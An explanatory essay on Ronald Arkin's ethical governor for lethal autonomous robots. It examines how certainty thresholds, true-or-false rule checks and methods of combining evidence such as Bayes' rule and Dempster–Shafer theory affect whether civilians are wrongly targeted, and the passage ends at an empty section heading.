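# Uncertain evidence and certainty thresholds in ethical governors for lethal robots

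## What an ethical governor is and what it has to be sure of

An ethical governor is a software component that checks each lethal action a robot is about to take against coded rules of war, and blocks the action if it breaks one. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the idea in the late 2000s for weapons that attack targets without a person confirming each shot. A rule against shooting civilians works only if the machine can identify civilians, which it has to do from camera images, radar returns and intelligence that may be poor. Arkin proposed that the perception system give each identification a certainty score, and that the governor allow an attack only when the score reaches a set level. It is unclear whether anyone can justify such a level, especially a fixed one.

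### Arkin's project

The US Army Research Office funded the work, which began in 2006 and ran for three years. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to that office, lists two aims. One was to find out what soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public thought of lethal robots. The other was to build an artificial "conscience", a set of limits on a robot's actions drawn from the laws of war and military orders. The grant covered a tenth of Arkin's time, half the time of three graduate students and part of an undergraduate's.

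Three publications describe the design. A 2007 technical report set out the motivation, the mathematics and the architecture. In 2009, a much shorter report by Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a prototype and its tests on a simulated unmanned aircraft. The fullest account is Arkin's book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, published in May 2009.

Arkin's case for the work starts from how human soldiers behave. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 US Army study of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. A machine need not feel anger or want revenge, so Arkin expects that even an imperfect one could do better than people. This seems a fair point about deliberate abuse, but a weaker one about honest mistakes. A soldier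 who beats a prisoner out of anger knows who the prisoner is, whereas a robot with a working governor would mostly endanger civilians by mistaking them for fighters. Arkin does give one example of an honest human mistake. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, perhaps partly because people under stress fit new information to what they already expect.

Doing better than soldiers may also be too low a standard for many people. In the project's survey, 66% of respondents wanted a higher ethical standard for a robot than for a soldier. The sample leaned towards young, educated men who liked technology, so the figure is only a rough guide to what the wider public would accept.

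### A check between the controller and the weapon

Arkin named the ethical governor after the governor on James Watt's steam engine. As the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outward and close down the steam valve, which keeps the speed within bounds. The ethical governor plays a similar role in a robot. The robot's controller, the software that turns sensor readings into behaviour, proposes actions, and the governor examines any lethal action before a command reaches the weapon.

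*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016; first published in 2012) describes the governor as largely a "bolt-on component". The robot's controller proposes attacks, and the governor can stop or alter them. If the controller proposes a lethal response that breaks a rule, the governor replaces it with the null response, which means no attack, or with an acceptable alternative. It also notifies the robot's planning software and the human operator of the rule at issue.

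The rules have two origins. The first is the laws of war, or international humanitarian law, which govern how armed forces may fight and include the Geneva Conventions. Their main requirement for a governor is distinction, which means that attackers must tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and protected places such as hospitals, and may aim only at the former. Arkin usually calls this "discrimination". The law also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The principle of proportionality forbids attacks that would do civilians excessive harm relative to the military gain.

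Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority on when and how its forces may use force, within the laws of war. For instance, a commander might allow attacks only inside a marked zone. The governor's prohibitions come from both the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The rules of engagement also create obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. The governor permits an attack only if no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the attack passes a further check on proportionality.

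The spinning weights in Watt's device respond directly to the engine speed they regulate, but no sensor measures whether a person is a combatant. The ethical governor's rules operate on assertions, true-or-false statements such as "the target is an enemy combatant", which other software has to produce from uncertain data. If that software gets an assertion wrong, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still permit an unlawful attack.

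### Scores, thresholds and errors

In the 2009 design, the perception system assigns each thing it detects a class, such as combatant, and a certainty score, which Arkin writes as λ. A truck might be labelled "enemy vehicle, 0.92". The threshold, τ, is the score a target must reach before the governor treats it as identified. The governor would forbid an attack on that truck if τ were 0.95, but would go on to check the other rules if τ were 0.90.

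Each class has its own threshold, set before a mission starts. A "fixed" threshold can mean one that stays the same during a mission but can change for the next, as in Arkin's design, or one that is the same for every mission. The second is a much stronger commitment and needs a separate defence.

The system can make two kinds of error at any threshold. A wrongful engagement is an attack on a person or object mistaken for a lawful target, as when a robot fires on a farmer because the perception system has classed a shovel as a rifle. A missed target is a lawful target that the system does not recognise, such as a fighter who walks past with a rifle under a coat. Raising τ should reduce wrongful engagements and increase missed targets, provided that identifications with higher scores are more likely to be correct.

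How often each error happens depends partly on the base rate, the share of all people or objects in an area that are lawful targets. If 20 fighters are hiding in a town of 1,000 people, the base rate is 2%. Even a system that wrongly flags only one civilian in a hundred will flag about ten civilians in that town, and at most 20 fighters.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Out of 100 vehicles that such a system scores at 0.9, about 90 are enemy vehicles. If λ is not calibrated, a commander who sets τ at 0.95 cannot tell from that threshold how many civilians the robot will attack.

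Arkin seems to have had high base rates in mind. The World (2013) carries a statement, written before the book appeared, in which Arkin said that the research was for "the so-called war after next". The robots were meant for total war and for special tasks such as hunting snipers or clearing buildings, not for places with many civilians. Arkin acknowledged that this ruled out many of the military involvements of the time. The restriction matters because an error rate that looks tolerable against a massed army in open country could be intolerable in a town.

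### Four questions about one target

Deciding whether a target is lawful involves several questions, and some of them have different answers in one of the prototype's test scenarios. The simulated aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral. They are combatants inside the zone where the orders allow attacks, but they are in a cemetery, which the rules treat as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack.

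When people talk about identification, most mean working out what the target is (a soldier, a civilian, a tank, a taxi), and Arkin's certainty score most plainly addresses that question. A target can also stop being lawful within seconds. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands still wears the same uniform and might keep the same high score for "combatant", but the law now forbids the attack. The target's location matters because the orders may permit force on one side of a road and forbid it on the other. Its surroundings matter because a hospital or a block of flats next to a legitimate convoy can make the attack unlawful.

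The evidence is better for some questions than for others. A camera may clearly show the class of a vehicle while an old map gives the wrong place for a clinic, and being sure of the vehicle doesn't make up for the error in the map. Even if a system answers each of the four questions correctly 95% of the time, it gets all four right only about 81% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Requiring 95% confidence in the class of the target is therefore much weaker than requiring 95% confidence that the attack is lawful.

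### The assumption under the design

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan called it a "major assumption" of their research that machines can achieve accurate target discrimination, with measures of uncertainty attached, despite the fog of war. Arkin and colleagues restated the assumption in the 2012 article and conceded that such discrimination was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". The design depends entirely on this assumption, and so do the two scenarios in the prototype report, in which the governor begins work once the simulated aircraft has identified its target. The scenarios show that the rules can block an attack on soldiers in a cemetery, but not that a real aircraft could tell soldiers from other mourners.

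Arkin and colleagues gave three reasons to expect the assumption to come true: faster processing, a wider range of sensors than people have, and military networks that pool data from many vantage points. Arkin adds elsewhere that a robot can hold fire when it is unsure because it has no need to protect itself. The sensors and networks are good reasons to expect more data sooner, but they seem weaker reasons to expect the right answer about a person's status, which can depend on what the person is doing and why. For example, more pictures of someone in ordinary clothes may not make it any clearer whether that person is a fighter.

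The philosopher Irina Spiegel (2024) argued in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that a governor needs a correct classification before any coded rule can help, and that in wars where fighters may not wear uniforms, this classification depends heavily on context and fits no ready-made scheme. Medical systems already beat most experts at context-dependent classification in areas such as radiology, and Spiegel thinks war robots might one day be statistically better soldiers. The medical comparison is limited, however, because a hospital can often check a scan against a biopsy, while an army may never learn whom it killed. Without that knowledge, it is hard to train a classifier or measure how often it errs.

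Arkin's list of open problems grew over time. The conclusion of Arkin's 117-page report of 2007, quoted on Bruce Schneier's blog (Schneier 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*), said that it was "too early to tell" whether the venture would succeed and listed four "daunting" problems: turning law into machine-usable form, keeping behaviour within ethical bounds, adapting after a violation, and assigning responsibility. Telling combatants from noncombatants was not among them. Arkin's later article on the case for ethical autonomy repeated the four almost unchanged and added a fifth, the development of perception algorithms with "superior target discrimination capabilities". The addition suggests that target discrimination had come to look like a research problem in its own right, and less like a part that other engineers would supply, though its absence from the 2007 list does not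 show that Arkin had overlooked it.

The concession about the state of the art also dates from 2012, and machine perception has improved a great deal since then, so it doesn't establish how well current systems perform. It does mean that anyone who wants to field a governor has to show that its perception system meets the assumption in the place where the robot will fight.

Arkin's latest estimate of when ethical autonomy might reach the battlefield is in a chapter of UNODA (2017), a volume from the United Nations disarmament office. Arkin placed the work in the "very early stages of basic research" and thought battlefield use was likely a decade or two away, which would mean between 2027 and 2037. Weapons with some autonomy were already widespread. Arkin cited a count of at least 30 countries that had or were developing systems, such as close-in defence guns, that can use force without direct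 human supervision, but such systems don't necessarily have an ethical governor. Researchers had meanwhile adapted the governor for health care, in a small robot that steps in when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver go wrong. In August 2024, Spiegel still wrote about war robots with an ethical governor as something that might exist one day. Neither source can establish what armies have built since.

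An outside reviewer judging such a design for a defence ministry would first trace how sensor data become the assertions that the rules check, and how the system combines separate pieces of evidence about what the target is and where. The reviewer would then test the scores, because a threshold means little until someone knows how often a claim scored at 0.95 is right. Law and ethics, not engineering, must settle how sure an attacker ought to be. That standard has to be set before anyone can sensibly choose a value for τ, ask whether it should stay fixed, or decide what the robot does when the evidence falls short. Finally, the reviewer would ask who has the authority to lower the threshold in the middle of a battle, since doing so can undo all of the earlier work.

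## Tracing how sensor data become the statements the rules check

Arkin's group built the 2009 prototype inside MissionLab, its own simulator for robot missions. The governor has an evidential reasoning half, which turns sensor readings and other data into assertions, and a constraint application half, which checks those assertions against the rules. Only true-or-false assertions pass from the first half to the second, so doubt about a target affects the outcome only if it changes which assertions the first half makes.

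### One decision cycle

A cycle begins when the robot's controller proposes an action, such as dropping a bomb on a group of soldiers. The evidence generator receives this proposal along with sensor readings, information about the target, the boundaries of the mission area and any intelligence from the wider military network. It turns these inputs into assertions about the robot and the target, such as "the target is close to a medical facility".

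In the design, the perception system supplies a target's class and certainty score as a pair, (p, λ), such as (combatant, 0.96). The target counts as identified if

λ ≥ τ

or in words, if the score is at least as high as the threshold. A score of 0.96 passes a threshold of 0.95, and the assertion "target is discriminated" becomes true. The published description of the prototype doesn't say which component makes this comparison, and it gives no value of λ or τ for any target. The group had not yet settled on a method for evidential reasoning, though it expected to use a probabilistic one.

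The evidence generator posts its assertions on the evidence blackboard, a shared store that the rule-checking half reads. It recomputes them each time the controller proposes an action, so a soldier who surrenders between cycles need not remain a target because of an old assertion. But if a robot watches a farmer for a long time, every cycle is another chance for a bad reading to push the farmer's "combatant" score over the threshold τ. If the chance is 1% per cycle and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 cycles is 63%. The real figure would probably be lower, since consecutive images of the same person tend to produce similar scores. Still, the published algorithm doesn't require a score to stay above τ for any length of time.

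On the other side of the blackboard, one component fetches the active rules from two databases, one for the laws of war and one for the current mission's rules of engagement. The constraint interpreter, a logic program written in Lisp, then evaluates each rule as a formula over the assertions. It takes the prohibitions first and blocks the attack if any of them comes out true. If they are all false, it looks for an obligation that is true, and one is enough. Let S be the situation, F the set of active prohibitions and O the set of active obligations. The condition for permission to fire (PTF) is then

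PTF(S) ⇔ (λ ≥ τ) ∧ (∀f ∈ F: ¬f(S)) ∧ (∃o ∈ O: o(S))

The target's score must reach the threshold, every active prohibition must be false, and at least one active obligation must be true. The algorithm runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has accepted responsibility.

An attack that meets this condition must still pass the proportionality check. A component called the collateral damage estimator tries out weapons and release positions, discards any position that would break a prohibition, and looks for the option that does the least harm to civilians and buildings. If even that option would do too much harm relative to the target's importance, the estimator tries a less powerful weapon, and reports failure if none is left. The 2009 pseudocode went straight from this search to "engage target", but Arkin and colleagues later published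 a version with an explicit branch for cases where no proportionate option exists.

The last component, the lethality permitter, sits between the controller and the weapons. It allows the attack if the other components report that the attack is permissible. If it receives a suppression message instead, the robot in the prototype continues its mission.

### The soldiers at the funeral

Arkin and colleagues based the cemetery scenario loosely on a real event. The simulated aircraft flies a set route with orders to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two marked zones. In the first zone, it finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. In these tests the controller proposed an attack on every enemy it had identified, so the governor was the only safeguard. The group expected a fielded robot's controller to have ethical limits of its own.

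The evidence generator posts assertions that include:

- target within kill zone
- target is discriminated
- target in proximity of a cultural landmark
- target is a muster (a gathering of troops)

The rule that blocks the attack is the "cultural proximity prohibition", which has this logical form:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

Both parts are true, so the prohibition is true and the interpreter sends a suppression message. It never gets as far as the obligations.

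People make some of the legal judgements in this example before the rule is applied. The rule's description covers buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity, as well as historic monuments. A cemetery is not on that list, so someone had to decide in advance that it would count as a landmark. Someone also had to decide how close is "near", since the rule gives no distance. An engineer could reverse the outcome by changing either decision, without changing the rule.

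In the second scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and an order to engage enemy convoys creates the obligation to attack it. The estimator compares weapons using figures invented for the scenario. A chain gun has a 2% chance of destroying a small convoy, a Hellfire missile 20% and a 500-pound guided bomb 90%, but the bomb endangers civilians within 2,000 feet. The estimator finds a release point for the bomb that leaves both buildings undamaged but might kill the people in the taxi. The convoy is important enough to allow limited collateral damage, so the governor permits the attack.

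These runs show that the governor applies its rules in the right order, searches for less harmful options and reports why it blocked an attack. They don't test whether the robot can identify objects from sensor data. In their survey of working systems, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) pointed out that the scenarios supplied the identifications. The other systems in the survey had much the same limitation, since they used either very simple evidential reasoning or an "oracle", a stand-in that supplies the facts. A more informative test would have deleted the cemetery from the robot's map, or given the cemetery a score of 0.6, to see whether the governor still blocked the attack.

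Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, used a thought experiment to examine what can go wrong before a robot applies its rules. The robot's only rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The rule is so simple that any failure must come from the facts the robot works with. The robot refuses a direct order to knock down someone else's red tower. But when the operator tells it to drive straight ahead, it drives into the tower, because nobody has programmed it to infer that driving forward would knock it down.

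Briggs then considers an operator who lies. One version of the robot believes the operator's claim that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. The next version trusts its own sensors, but it knocks the tower down when the operator falsely says that the owner has given it away. Finally, the designers make the robot disbelieve everything an operator says after an unethical order, which prevents honest users who mixed up the towers from correcting their mistake.

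A camera can't directly detect ownership or combatant status. A governor that accepts intelligence from a military network also has a weakness like the one in Briggs's robot, because a false report that a clinic has closed could remove the only assertion that would have blocked an attack.

### What a true-or-false statement leaves out

If the certainty scores are well calibrated, the system misidentifies about 40 of every 1,000 targets scored at 0.96, but only about one of every 1,000 scored at 0.999. Both scores pass a threshold of 0.95, so the system puts the same statement on the blackboard in either case. A target scored at 0.94 carries nearly the same risk of error as one scored at 0.96, yet only the one scored at 0.96 can lead to an attack.

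Any threshold has this effect, but it matters more here because the governor compares λ with τ early, and later steps could use λ. If 20 people each score 0.96 as combatants, the expected number of civilians among them is 0.8. The published algorithm does not feed λ into the estimate of collateral damage, so the estimator would presumably count all 20 as combatants and record no civilian deaths among them. The prototype's table forbids any collateral damage for a target of the lowest importance. The governor could still permit an attack on this group as such a target, even though, by the robot's own scores, the attack would probably kill a civilian.

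True-or-false statements still have advantages. When the governor blocks an attack, it can report the rule and the facts that triggered it, and Dennis and Fisher list it among the systems that can explicitly justify their reasoning. Developers can also prove properties of software that uses such statements. The survey describes ETHAN, a decision-making program tested on scenarios with unmanned aircraft. Its developers used model checking, which examines every state a program can reach, to verify that ETHAN chose a plan that broke an ethical principle only if all the other plans were worse. To verify another robot, which ranked its options by weighted scores, researchers first converted the scores into logical comparisons.

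A proof of this kind covers only the reasoning from the assertions onwards, so it would still hold if the governor's perception system misidentified every civilian as a combatant.

### How errors add up

The attack on the convoy complies with the rules only if five statements are all true: the vehicles belong to the enemy, they are inside the zone, their crews have not surrendered, no cultural landmark is nearby, and the hospital is out of the bomb's range. If each statement is 95% likely to be true and independent of the others, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, compared with the 81% calculated earlier for four statements.

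Errors in the field would not be independent. A fault in the robot's navigation could put the zone, the landmark and the hospital in the wrong place together. If the five errors never coincide, the chance that all five statements are true falls to 75%, and if they always coincide, it rises to 95%. Being 95% sure of all five, whatever the pattern of errors, requires being 99% sure of each.

These figures describe statements that only just meet the standard, and many would exceed it. Some errors are also harmless to civilians. If the robot wrongly concludes that the convoy is next to a museum, it holds fire and misses a target. The dangerous errors are those that permit an attack that should have been blocked. Three of the five statements are that there is no surrender, no landmark and no hospital in range, and the prototype's rules represent each of these only by the lack of an assertion that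 would have blocked the attack.

### When a doubtful landmark counts as none

The cultural-property rule blocks an attack only if the blackboard holds an assertion that the target is near a landmark. Suppose a convoy stops beside a building that may be a mosque. The perception system gives "mosque" a score of 0.6, but the threshold for landmarks is 0.95, the same as for combatants. The score is below the threshold, so the assertion is never added to the blackboard and the prohibition evaluates to false. If an obligation applies and the attack passes the proportionality check, the governor permits it, despite a 60% chance that the building is a mosque. A high threshold protects people from being misidentified as combatants, but using it for landmarks leaves this building unprotected.

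This is an inference from the published rule, and Arkin's group did not report such a case. It assumes that the interpreter treats a missing assertion as false, a common convention in simple logic programs, and that landmarks must reach a high threshold. The published design doesn't specify either point. Each class has its own threshold, so a commander could set a low one for landmarks, but the design doesn't require it.

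A cautious governor would need a high threshold for assertions that permit fire and a low one for assertions that forbid it. With thresholds of 0.95 for "enemy vehicle" and 0.05 for "mosque", the doubtful building would block the attack at a score of 0.6 or even 0.1. The robot could then fire only if it were more than 95% sure that no mosque was there.

The problem is milder when it is unclear whether a person is a combatant or a civilian. If the scores for the two classes add up to one, a person who scores 0.6 as a civilian scores only 0.4 as a combatant, and the identity check fails. The scores for a convoy and the building beside it are not linked in this way, nor are those for a soldier's uniform and raised hands. A soldier can score 0.99 as a combatant and 0.5 as surrendering, and a single high threshold would turn only the first score into an assertion.

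One of the cultural-property rule's two conditions is "TargetDiscriminated", so the rule doesn't apply to a target that the robot has failed to identify. This does no harm in the prototype, because the algorithm separately refuses to attack unidentified targets. But if a developer reused the rule in a system without that check, the rule wouldn't forbid an attack on an unidentified truck beside a mosque.

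Arkin's 2007 report forbids the robot from responding lethally in a situation the rules don't cover. In the 2009 algorithm, this requirement corresponds to the need for at least one obligation. It would stop an attack on a boat if the orders mention only soldiers, convoys and tanks. But it doesn't close the gap, because an order to attack convoys also covers a convoy beside a building that might be a mosque. On a stricter reading, the rules would cover a situation only once the robot had determined whether each prohibition applies. That would close the gap, but the published algorithm contains no such test.

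Low thresholds for prohibitions can also block lawful attacks. If a governor has 20 prohibitions, and each has an independent 5% chance of blocking a lawful attack by mistake, the governor will block about 64% of lawful attacks. An enemy who knew about the low thresholds could also park beside any building that looked vaguely like a clinic to avoid attack. These problems are reasons to choose the low threshold carefully, and 0.05 may well be the wrong number for some kinds of site, but they don't seem to justify requiring near-certainty that a building is a mosque before protecting it.

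### Carrying the doubt into the rules

A different design would keep the probabilities while it applied the rules, and turn them into a yes or no only at the end. In the same example, the convoy is 96% likely to be an enemy one, and the building beside it is 60% likely to be a mosque. If the two errors are independent, the chance that the convoy is an enemy one and the building is not a mosque is 0.96 × 0.4, or about 38%. A governor that blocked any attack with more than a 5% chance of breaking a rule would therefore block this one. It would also treat a score of 0.999 differently from 0.96. It would still need a threshold, but it could apply a single one to the chance that the attack breaks a rule, which is closer to what a commander needs to know.

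The logic in Arkin's prototype could not do this. The group's diagram labels the rule-checking half "deontic logic", a family of logics for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, but the prototype's rules used propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". Arkin and colleagues later described the approach as needing only first-order predicate logic, which can also describe individual things and their properties, because the laws of war and rules of engagement are fairly clear about what they require and forbid. This is a reasonable argument for simple rules, but it doesn't deal with uncertain facts. A robot may be unsure whether a building is a hospital even when the rule "Do not attack hospitals" is clear.

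Logicians have developed some of the pieces a richer design would need. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) describes the deontic cognitive event calculus, a formal language. Researchers have used it to automate several kinds of moral reasoning, including the doctrine of double effect, which can excuse the foreseen deaths of innocent people if they are an unintended side effect. *Strength Factors* (2017) takes a cut-down version of this calculus and adds degrees of uncertainty to beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. That could help with the problem Briggs raised, where a robot has to judge whether its operator is lying or merely confused.

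The demonstration in *Strength Factors* is a solution to the lottery paradox, which is closely relevant to certainty thresholds. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who accepts every statement that is at least 99% likely will believe that each ticket will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is false. A governor with a threshold of 0.95 has a similar problem in a crowd. If it scores 100 people at 0.95 each, it will assert that each one is a combatant, even though its scores imply that about five are not.

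Solving a logic puzzle doesn't show that a system can control a weapon. The degrees of uncertainty in *Strength Factors* also come from Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher who ranked beliefs by how well justified they are. The designers wanted a system that could justify its uncertainty to people, and a ranking may be easier to explain to a commander than a probability. But ranks can't be multiplied, so a ranking alone would not show how five small doubts combine into a 23% chance of error.

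Dennis and Fisher wrote in 2018 that the field lacked an understanding of how far a system should attach measures of uncertainty and severity to the facts its ethical rules use. They proposed a central "arbiter" that applies the rules and draws on several evidential reasoners, each responsible for one ethical feature of the surroundings. In a weapon, one reasoner might detect signs of surrender and another protected buildings. This design seems to suit separate thresholds, one for each reasoner. An arbiter that worked with probabilities would also have to take into account which reasoners shared a sensor or a map, because those reasoners could all be wrong at the same time.

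## Combining evidence about who or what the target is

Arkin's group left open how the governor should combine evidence. The three main candidates are Bayes' rule, Dempster–Shafer theory and imprecise probability. Bayes' rule produces a single probability that a person is a combatant. Dempster–Shafer theory produces two numbers, for how far the evidence supports that claim and how far it leaves the claim open. Imprecise probability produces a range. The governor's rules accept only true-or-false assertions, so with any of these methods the designer must also decide which number to compare with the threshold τ.

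In the 2009 design, the evidential reasoning step updates the perception system's initial score with intelligence from the military network. The examples below likewise start with one sensor and then add reports from other sources. Their figures are invented.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Bayes' rule starts from how likely a claim was before the new evidence and adjusts that figure by how strongly the evidence favours the claim. It is simplest in terms of odds. If 5% of the people in an area are combatants, the odds that a random person there is one are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is

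P(C | E) / P(¬C | E) = [P(C) / P(¬C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

where C means that the person is a combatant, ¬C that the person is a civilian, and E is the evidence. The left side is the odds after the evidence. The first bracket is the odds before it, which come from the base rate. The second is the likelihood ratio: how many times more likely the evidence is if the person is a combatant than if the person is a civilian.

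Suppose a sensor flags 90% of combatants and 5% of civilians, a likelihood ratio of 18. In an area where 5% of people are combatants, a flag raises the odds that a person is a combatant from 1:19 to 18:19, a probability of 49%. Among 1,000 people there, the sensor flags 45 of the 50 combatants and about 48 of the 950 civilians, so slightly more than half of the people it flags are civilians. If half the people in the area are combatants, a flag from the same sensor gives a probability of 95%.

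There might also be an intercepted phone call and a patrol report, each with a likelihood ratio of 6. If they are independent of the sensor and of each other, the ratios multiply. In the area with 5% combatants, the phone call raises the probability from 49% to 85%, and the patrol report then raises it to 97%.

| Base rate | Sensor flag alone | With one report | With both reports | Likelihood ratio needed for 95% |
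|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 69% | 93% | 931 |
| 5% | 49% | 85% | 97% | 361 |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.8% | 19 |

The top row has the same base rate as the town described earlier. Evidence that would pass a 0.95 threshold in the second area would not pass it in the town.

The perception system's own score can hide this problem, because engineers often train classifiers on similar numbers of examples from each class. A system trained on equal numbers of combatants and civilians would give the flagged person a score of about 0.95. That score would be right for the training data but far too high in an area where 5% of people are combatants. Someone has to correct it for the proportion of combatants where the robot is operating, and the published design includes no step for that.

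The correction needs a base rate, and it is often unclear which one to use. The share of combatants may be 5% in the district, 1% in its market and 60% around a certain farmhouse at night. A narrower group fits the person better but provides fewer observations for estimating the rate. A commander can also use this choice to make the governor more permissive without changing τ. Reclassifying a district from 5% combatants to 50% cuts the likelihood ratio needed to reach 95% by a factor of 19. Some people object on moral grounds to counting a neighbourhood's statistics against a person who lives there, but leaving out the base rate has the same effect as assuming a rate of 50%, which is usually much worse for civilians.

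Arkin reported that respondents to the project's survey found crowd control the least acceptable role for robots and reconnaissance the most acceptable. Base rates aren't part of the survey summary, but they give a reason to agree about crowd control, since nearly everyone in a crowd is usually a civilian.

Evidence against an identification counts too. If a second, independent sensor of the same type scans the person and does not flag them, the likelihood ratio is 10/95, or about 0.11, and the probability falls from 97% to 78%. A system that collects reports of suspected fighters but discards the occasions when a sensor did not flag anyone would produce scores that are too high.

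### Sources that repeat one another

If the patrol's report only repeats the intercepted call, it adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 85%. A governor that counted both as independent evidence would calculate 97% and, with a 95% threshold, treat the person as identified.

A military network can easily count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a drone reports a suspected fighter based on one blurred image, and an analyst enters the report in a database. A second system later retrieves the entry and treats it as separate intelligence about the same person. The drone may even retrieve its own report and treat it as confirmation. After a few such exchanges, the single image could look like agreement among several sources.

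Even a moderate chance of copying removes most of a report's value. Suppose the patrol, working independently, reports 60% of combatants and 10% of civilians, and there is an even chance that it has passed on the earlier report. A copied report would have appeared whether the person was a combatant or a civilian. The chance of seeing the second report is therefore 80% for a combatant and 55% for a civilian, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.5 instead of 6, and the probability that the person is a combatant rises only from 85% to 89%.

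One remedy for double counting is to attach a record of origin to every report and count each original observation once. When the origin is unknown, a cautious system would treat the report as a repeat. It would then miss some targets, because some of those reports would be independent.

Sources can also be wrong together without copying each other. Two cameras on one drone see the same shovel from the same angle, and two drones that run the same classifier may both misclassify it as a rifle. Devitt (2021) notes in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a fault in an autonomous weapon could recur across hundreds or thousands of copies. Devitt's point is that people will expect more of such a weapon than of a soldier, but the possibility of a shared fault also makes agreement among the copies weak evidence.

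An enemy can also tamper with a source. In one of Devitt's examples, a soldier in a tank is aiming at a building that is a lawful target. A usually reliable data feed warns that civilians are walking past. The enemy has intercepted the feed and invented the warning to stop the shot, but by coincidence there are civilians outside. The soldier's belief that civilians are there seems well justified, though it is true only by luck. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who showed in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

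Devitt considers an answer from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the facts. To meet this test, the soldier must be someone who would not have believed civilians were there if they had not been. A belief based on the false feed fails because the feed would have shown civilians in any case. In Bayesian terms, the feed's likelihood ratio is 1 however reliable it was last month, so a good record offers little protection against an opponent who chooses when to interfere. The soldier's mistaken trust happens to protect people here, but it would endanger them if the feed falsely showed armed men in a family's house.

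Devitt also describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own vision software, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications and has only its camera and internal systems, it may no longer have enough evidence to identify a target and may have to withdraw. Bayes' rule handles this loss correctly if the sources are independent. In the earlier example, losing both reports lowers the probability from 97% back to 49%. A simpler system that averaged the scores of the sources still working might show no drop.

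For these reasons Devitt proposes a hybrid in which a drone uses Bayesian degrees of belief for low-risk tasks, such as navigating and classifying what its camera sees, but has to meet a stricter standard of "reflective knowledge" before it uses lethal force. It would have to examine how it reached its conclusion, with appropriate human input. This seems a sensible addition to a threshold, but a belief has to be true to count as knowledge, and a machine can't confirm that its conclusion is true by examining its own reasoning. In practice, the standard would have to consist of things that a machine or an operator can check, such as whether all the usual sources are working and whether the reports have separate origins.

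### Leaving some belief unassigned

Bayes' rule requires a base rate and, for every source, two error rates, and an army entering a new area may have none of them. In Dempster–Shafer theory, part of a source's support can be left unassigned. The statistician Arthur Dempster developed the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in 1976.

Each source divides a total "mass" of 1 among the possible answers and sets of answers. Suppose a camera gives a mass of 0.6 to "combatant" and leaves 0.4 on "combatant or civilian", which means "unknown". The 0.4 is not support for "civilian". It could represent a 40% chance that the image is too poor to mean anything. The theory then defines two quantities:

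- Belief in a claim is the total mass that implies it, here 0.6 for "combatant".
- Plausibility is the total mass that is compatible with it, here 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.

A second source, an informant, assigns 0.5 to "combatant" and leaves 0.5 unknown. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses of the two sources and assigns each product to the answer that both allow. Only the product of the two "unknown" masses, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, stays unknown. The remaining 0.8 goes to "combatant".

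A third source, a local official, gives 0.5 to "civilian" and leaves 0.5 unknown. Some of the products now contradict each other. The 0.8 for "combatant" times the 0.5 for "civilian" gives 0.4 of mass that no answer can hold. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest so that it again totals 1:

- combatant: 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67
- civilian: 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17
- unknown: 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17

Belief in "combatant" is now 0.67 and its plausibility is 0.83. A cautious governor would compare belief with τ, because plausibility also counts evidence that is merely consistent with the claim. With the camera alone, the plausibility of "combatant" was 1, which would have passed any threshold.

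Like Bayes' rule, Dempster's rule assumes that sources are independent, so it counts the same evidence twice when one source repeats another. Combining the camera's report with a copy of itself raises belief from 0.6 to 0.84.

Without a base rate, the combined belief doesn't reflect how common combatants are in a given place. Before the official's report, the belief in "combatant" was 0.8, and it would have been 0.8 whether the target was in a barracks or a market. An engineer can add the base rate as one more source. If 5% of the people there are combatants, that source gives 0.05 to "combatant" and 0.95 to "civilian", and the combined belief in "combatant" falls from 0.8 to 0.21. This also leaves no mass on "unknown", so belief and plausibility become equal and the method gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. Dempster–Shafer theory therefore seems most useful where nobody can estimate the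 base rate, but a belief of 0.8 in such a place does not mean an 80% chance that the target is a combatant.

### When sources contradict each other

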